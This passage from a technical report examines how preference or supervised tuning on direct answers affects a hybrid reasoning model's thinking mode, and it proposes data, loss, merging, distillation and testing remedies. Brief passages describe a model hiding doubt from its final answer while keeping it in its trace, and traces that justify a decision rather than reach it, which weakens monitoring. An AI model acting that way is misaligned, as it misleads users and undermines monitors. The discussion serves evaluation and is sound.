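| Qwen3-0.6B, none | 35.4% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 39.8% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, PRDO | 41.3% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 55.0% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 54.7% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, PRDO | 55.6% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 38.8% |

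Direct-mode training can greatly change thinking-mode confidence while barely affecting accuracy. In Qwen3-1.7B, PRDO cut the ECE by four-fifths, while accuracy stayed within a point of the original. It also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding which questions to answer. With the best confidence threshold and errors limited to 20 per cent, the PRDO model could answer 46.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 0.7 per cent for the GRPO model.

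GRPO made little difference to the ECE, but the original models had little room to become more overconfident. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 55 per cent of the time with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. The trace usually contains an answer before the model gives its final one, so the token probability may mostly reflect how likely the model is to copy that answer. Yoon and colleagues found, with a larger model and different questions, that stated confidence in thinking mode can be much better calibrated.

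The results were less clear on a second task, in which the models judged whether a proposed answer to a maths problem was correct. With thinking on, PRDO ranked answers better than GRPO in the smaller model but not in the larger one. When Gao and colleagues trained the larger model on this task with thinking on, PRDO did about as well as it had after direct-mode training, so the effect seems to have transferred almost completely.

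The token limit complicates all these comparisons. When an output reached it, the researchers closed the trace and asked for the answer, so the confidence in those cases reflects unfinished reasoning. PRDO models hit the limit more often than GRPO models in every comparison. For Qwen3-0.6B on the second task, 25.7 per cent of outputs reached it with PRDO and 12.5 per cent with GRPO. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that their comparison reflects both the quality of the confidence and how often outputs were cut off.

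On MMLU-Pro, a truncation difference of about six points is too small to explain an ECE gap of 0.34 or more. A larger concern is that about a third or more of every model's outputs were cut off. PRDO's direct-mode training also included many answers whose reasoning was interrupted (about 24 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B late in training), so it may have taught the models to be cautious after unfinished reasoning. PRDO's calibration advantage could be smaller with complete traces.

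### After DPO on direct answers

No published study seems to report thinking-mode calibration after DPO on direct answers. Gao and colleagues used SFT rather than DPO to train models to answer without any reasoning. This reduced Qwen3-1.7B's ECE in direct mode from 0.53 to 0.18, but they did not test that version with thinking on.

The SFT result doesn't suggest that DPO would have the same effect. For a single answer token, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, whereas the DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If better calibration can pass from direct mode to thinking mode, as it did with PRDO, overconfidence probably can too. The effect on token probabilities might be small, because they were already close to certainty after a reasoning trace. The effect would also depend on the preference pairs, since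 a preference between two friendly replies gives little information about which of two facts is true.

Calibration could worsen more for stated confidence. In thinking mode, the engineer's model might still write "I'm not sure" in its trace, because her pairs don't train the trace directly. But if annotators preferred assured answers, the reply after the trace might omit that doubt. *TRAPSBench* tests vision-language models for this fault by checking whether the trace contains doubt that the final answer omits. A monitor that reads the trace could still detect the doubt, even though it would be hidden from a user who sees only the answer.

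## How to keep the reasoning mode intact and check it

Engineers can protect the thinking mode through the training data, the loss function or the training settings. If that fails, they can repair the model afterwards or give each mode its own weights. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies with DPO on direct answers alone, so most of the evidence comes from SFT.

### Preparing the data

The easiest precaution is to put the empty think block in the prompt rather than in the answers. The engineer formats each prompt with thinking turned off, so that it already ends with the block, and leaves the block out of both answers. This doesn't change the loss with plain DPO, but it protects her if she later adds a likelihood term or switches to APO-down, since both act directly on the block when it is part of the answer.

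ms-swift's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a training toolkit from Alibaba's ModelScope platform, suggests another way to mark the mode: adding /no_think to each training prompt. The model can then associate direct answers with the flag and still reason when the flag is absent. The guide gives no measurements, and the flag is useful only for models that have learned to follow it.

Adding preference pairs with reasoning traces should protect the thinking mode more, because training then acts on the traces directly. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face generated thinking pairs on the same subjects as its non-reasoning data, which seems wise because traces are most at risk on those subjects. The main drawback is the compute needed for such long outputs, which Hugging Face limited to 24,000 tokens per example.

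The model can also write its own thinking examples. For SFT, ms-swift's guide suggests having a Qwen3 model answer 10,000 general instructions in thinking mode and mixing the results with the direct data. The guide's sample command cuts off each output at 4,096 tokens, so anyone who copies it should discard the outputs that reach the limit. Otherwise, they will train the model on thinking traces that never close.

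Training a model on its own outputs does not fully preserve its abilities, though. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells model-training tools, describes SFT of Qwen3-32B on its own answers to chat prompts. The model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The suggested explanation is that each batch is a small sample that differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so training on it changes the model a little, and the remaining examples then no longer match the model either.

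A third option is to have another model write reasoning traces for the existing pairs. When Twist and colleagues did this, GPT-5-mini gave usable traces for only 90 per cent of the answers, even after retrying the failures. A preference pair needs two traces, so if failures were independent, 81 per cent of pairs would be complete. The engineer would have to drop the rest, because a pair with a trace on only one side directly trains the model's choice of mode.

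Such traces also have a drawback for monitoring. The teacher sees the answer before writing reasons for it, so the model may learn to write traces that justify a decision rather than lead to one. Sampling new outputs in thinking mode and ranking them avoids this problem but is more expensive.

### Leaving the block out of the loss

If the training software counts the empty block as part of the answer, the engineer can exclude it from the loss. In ms-swift, the setting is `--loss_scale ignore_empty_think`, which the guide recommends over adding /no_think. This setting matches the exact text of Qwen3's block, including the blank line after each tag. A model that marks direct mode differently, such as GLM-4.7-Flash, which uses only a closing tag, may need another tool.

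ThinkPack, the library that Twist and colleagues released with their study, detects the reasoning format from the model's chat template. It can mask the reasoning block alone or together with the prompt, and users can specify the tags if it doesn't recognise them. Masking preserved most reasoning traces in three of the four main models, and it also worked for the larger Qwen3-14B.

Those results come from SFT, and ms-swift also documents its setting for SFT. In plain DPO, masking a block that appears in both answers changes nothing, because the block already cancels. With APO-down or a likelihood term, masking removes the loss's direct effect on the block's probability. To check whether the setting works in a preference run, the engineer can compare the log-probability the software calculates for the same answer with the setting on and off. The two values should differ clearly after a thinking-mode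 prompt, where the block is unlikely.

### Training less, and stopping earlier

SmolLM3's results suggest starting at about a twentieth of the SFT learning rate, with no more than 100,000 pairs. It also helps to save checkpoints throughout the run, because the last one may not be the best.

In Twist and colleagues' results for Olmo-3-7B, stopping training early would have improved both chemistry accuracy and the share of valid traces on GSM8K. In the model's default format, chemistry accuracy peaked at 29.3 per cent partway through training, when 83.4 per cent of its GSM8K traces were valid. By the end, these figures had fallen to 19.9 and 44.9 per cent.

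To decide when to stop training, the engineer would need to measure the valid-trace rate at each checkpoint and reject any checkpoint where the rate is too low, even if its chat replies are the best. Accuracy is not a safe guide, since Qwen3-8B scored highest on chemistry after it had stopped producing reasoning traces on those questions.

LoRA did not prevent the collapse in Twist and colleagues' runs. Similarly, when Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, using LoRA reduced how much the model learned from them, but the model still became worse at following instructions. The main benefit of LoRA is that an engineer can later weaken or remove the change, because the original weights are still there.

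### Merging with the original model

Merging averages the weights of two models with the same architecture. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_1$ the tuned one, the merged model is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_0,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the original. With LoRA, this is the same as multiplying the adapter's contribution by $1-\alpha$. It needs no further training, so the engineer can test several values cheaply.

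Hugging Face blended 10 per cent of a checkpoint from before SFT into SmolLM3. This restored the base model's score on RULER, a long-document test, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and preserved performance on a wide range of other tasks. Blending in a small share of an older checkpoint can therefore restore a lost ability, although Hugging Face did not use the method to repair a thinking mode.

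Merging can also work very badly. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B's base model, one only on traces and the other only on direct answers, and averaged them. The thinking copy scored 22.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and the direct copy 4.7 per cent. The merged model scored 9.3 per cent and still used reflective words when asked for direct answers. Both copies had started from a base model with no chat training and learned very different behaviour. A short DPO run on a finished model should change the weights much less, so merging the result with the original is probably safer.

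Merging also removes some of what the engineer wanted to teach the model. If mixing in 10 per cent of the original model restores the reasoning traces, she may not notice the difference in tone, but if it takes 50 per cent, she would probably do better to train again more gently.

### Using the original model as a teacher

On-policy distillation can restore lost behaviour without undoing all of the tuning. The tuned model writes an output, and the original model reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The score for token $y_t$ is

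$$r_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the model under repair. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

Suppose tuning has raised the probability of skipping the trace from 1 to 60 per cent. The tuned model then gets a score of $\log(0.01/0.60) \approx -4.1$ when it skips the trace and $\log(0.99/0.40) \approx 0.9$ when it starts to reason. The method doesn't need finished outputs, so the engineer could repair skipped traces by generating only the first few tokens of each output, which takes little compute. She would need much longer outputs to repair traces that never close.

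Thinking Machines Lab tested this on the model it had trained on company documents. The repair used general chat prompts from Tülu 3, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table shows accuracy on questions about the documents and scores on IFEval.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
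| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points on IFEval, and the model's knowledge of the documents improved too. Mixing in chat data had reduced the loss, but no proportion prevented it entirely.

Thinking Machines Lab reports in its documentation that IFEval scores recovered within about 100 steps. With the default of 64 prompts per step and four outputs per prompt, 100 steps require 25,600 outputs. If each output averaged 4,400 tokens, as Qwen3-8B's do on MATH500 with thinking on, the engineer would have to generate more than 110 million tokens. Chat prompts would probably need fewer.

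The test did not involve reasoning traces. It was also easier than the engineer's case in one respect, because the company's documents had little to do with following instructions, so restoring one ability did not have to weaken the other. The engineer's original model is less friendly than her new one, so using it as a teacher on chat prompts would train the new tone away. She could instead run the repair in thinking mode on maths and coding problems, then check that the model's direct answers are still friendly.

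### Giving each mode its own weights

Wang and colleagues propose Path-Lock Expert, an architecture that separates the modes inside the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information, and a feed-forward part, which processes it. Path-Lock Expert makes two copies of every feed-forward part, one for thinking and one for direct answers. The last /think or /no_think flag in the prompt determines which copy the model uses for the whole output. The modes share everything else, including attention.

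During training, the unselected copy receives no updates. The model needs about 1.67 times the storage of an ordinary one, compared with twice the storage for two separate models. The computation per token stays the same.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used SFT to train both this architecture and an ordinary model on 27,000 traces and 27,000 direct answers. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

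| Model | Thinking accuracy | Direct accuracy | Direct length | Reflective words per direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 35.3% | 8,665 tokens | 6.0 |
| Path-Lock Expert | 61.3% | 44.7% | 4,101 tokens | 0.35 |

The separation clearly improved direct mode and left thinking accuracy about the same. The results are less encouraging for a model that is already hybrid, like the engineer's. When Wang and colleagues converted and trained the hybrid Qwen3-4B, its thinking accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only slightly, from 61.7 to 60.0 per cent, but its average output in that mode grew from 11,596 to 31,733 tokens. On GPQA, thinking accuracy fell from 53.1 to 48.0 per cent. They did not train an ordinary version of this model for comparison, so the long traces in the training data, rather than the architecture, may have caused these changes.

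DPO on direct answers would leave the thinking copy unchanged but could still change the shared attention. This matters because direct-mode training seems to have much of its effect in the attention heads that attend to the empty block. The engineer could prevent such changes by freezing all the shared parts and training only the direct copy, which would keep the thinking mode identical to the model she downloaded. Wang and colleagues confirmed that a converted model gives the same output as the original before training, but they did not try freezing the shared parts.

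A LoRA adapter offers the same guarantee with far less storage. The engineer trains it on her direct pairs, and her software loads it only when thinking is off. Wang and colleagues mention adapters for each mode as an untested alternative, and suspect that small ones may not separate the modes as well. Weaker separation matters less here because the model can already answer in both modes and the adapter only has to change the tone of one. Keeping two full models, the original for thinking and the tuned one for direct answers, is simpler but doubles the storage.

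With any of these arrangements, a user who turns thinking on mid-conversation may have to wait while the model processes the earlier messages again, because the stored results come from different weights. The larger drawback is that the model will not become friendlier in thinking mode. If the engineer wants that too, she has to change the weights that produce the reasoning and then test what else has changed.

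### Testing both models in both modes

The test compares outputs from the original and tuned models, each with thinking on and off. Testing only the tuned model can mislead, because some hybrid models do worse with thinking on even before tuning. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, found that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 40.9 per cent with thinking and 42.4 per cent without it on five tests of maths, science and coding. Thinking raised its AIME 2025 score from 53.3 to 70.0 per cent but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 35.9 to 21.6 per cent.

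The engineer should use three kinds of prompt: chat prompts like her training data, problems the original model solves only sometimes, and conversations in which the user turns thinking on after a few direct replies. She can keep the settings the same throughout and record the following for each thinking-mode output.

| Property | What to record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Share that are valid, empty, missing or truncated | A lower valid-trace rate |
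| Truncation | Whether each unfinished trace reached the token limit | More traces that stop early, which a higher limit cannot fix |
| Accuracy | Accuracy over all outputs, and over those with a valid trace | The first falls while the second holds steady |
| Length | Ratio of the tuned model's trace length to the original's on each prompt | A typical ratio far from 1 |
| Monitoring | g-mean² on prompts with and without a misleading cue | A lower score, with missing traces counted as unflagged |
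| Calibration | Brier score and AUROC of stated confidence | A higher Brier score or lower AUROC |

ThinkPack can do the first of these automatically. Twist and colleagues checked 100 of its classifications by hand and agreed with all of them. For direct-mode outputs, engineers need to measure only accuracy, length and the number of reflective words, and run their chat test for friendliness.

She can also detect that the mode switch is weakening before any traces disappear. After each thinking-mode prompt, she records the probability the model assigns to an opening think tag and to a complete empty think block, which doesn't require generating any text. If the template already supplies the opening tag, she records the probability that the model closes the trace immediately.

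### How many prompts the test needs

With 256 prompts, the number in each of Twist and colleagues' tests, a true valid-trace rate of 95 per cent has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{256}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The measured rate will usually be within about 2.7 points of the true one. If the engineer tested the two models on different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

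Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the original gives a valid trace on 243 of the 256 prompts and the tuned model on 233, a drop of 3.9 points. If these were separate sets of prompts, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the result inconclusive. But with the same prompts, the engineer can count how many changed in each direction, say 12 that lost a valid trace after tuning and 2 that gained one. If tuning had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

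Detecting rare failures takes more than 256 prompts. Even if all 256 traces are valid, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, which Twist and colleagues use for the untuned models, has a lower bound of 98.5 per cent. The model could still be skipping its trace on about one request in 70.

Some of the other measures are noisier. With one attempt at each of AIME's 30 problems, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 points. Expected calibration error is biased upward by chance differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin. With 256 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.06. The Brier score avoids this bias and lets the engineer compare the models answer by answer.

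### Finding the cause

If the tuned model does worse, these tests won't show whether the direct answers, the preference loss or too much training caused the damage. Four training runs from the same original model would help separate these causes: DPO on direct pairs, DPO on thinking pairs, DPO on both, and SFT on the preferred direct answers alone.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
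| DPO on direct pairs and the original model | The full effect of the engineer's kind of training |
| DPO on both and DPO on thinking pairs | The effect of direct pairs when the model also trains on traces |
| DPO on both and DPO on direct pairs | How far thinking pairs protect the thinking mode |
| SFT and DPO on direct answers | The effect of learning from a contrast rather than by imitation |

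Suppose the original model's valid-trace rate is 98 per cent. It falls to 90 per cent after DPO on direct pairs, but only to 97 per cent after DPO on thinking pairs or on both. Direct pairs alone would then lower the rate by 8 points, but adding them to thinking pairs would not lower it further.

The thinking and direct pairs should differ only in whether they contain traces. One strong and one weak model could answer the same prompts with thinking on and then off, as Ai2 did with two Qwen3 models for part of the Olmo 3 data. The combined run should include every pair from the other two DPO runs, because replacing some direct pairs with thinking pairs would change the number of both. It will take twice as many steps as either of those runs, so a longer run on direct pairs alone would show whether the extra training matters.

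The first SFT run should use thinking-mode prompts, with the empty thinking block in the answer and included in the loss, since that is how SFT could teach the model to skip its reasoning trace. A control run with the block masked from the loss would show how much of the damage comes from training on the block. SFT and DPO also change the weights by different amounts at the same learning rate, so comparing checkpoints with similar chat scores would be fairer than comparing checkpoints from the same step.

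Each run needs to be repeated with several random seeds. In Twist and colleagues' experiments, otherwise identical runs differed by up to 6.6 points in their final valid-trace rate, nearly as much as the effect in the example above. With three seeds, the four basic runs become 12. Each of Twist and colleagues' SFT runs took about a day on one NVIDIA H200 GPU, including 20 rounds of testing. DPO processes two answers per prompt, so the whole comparison would probably take two to four weeks on a single GPU.
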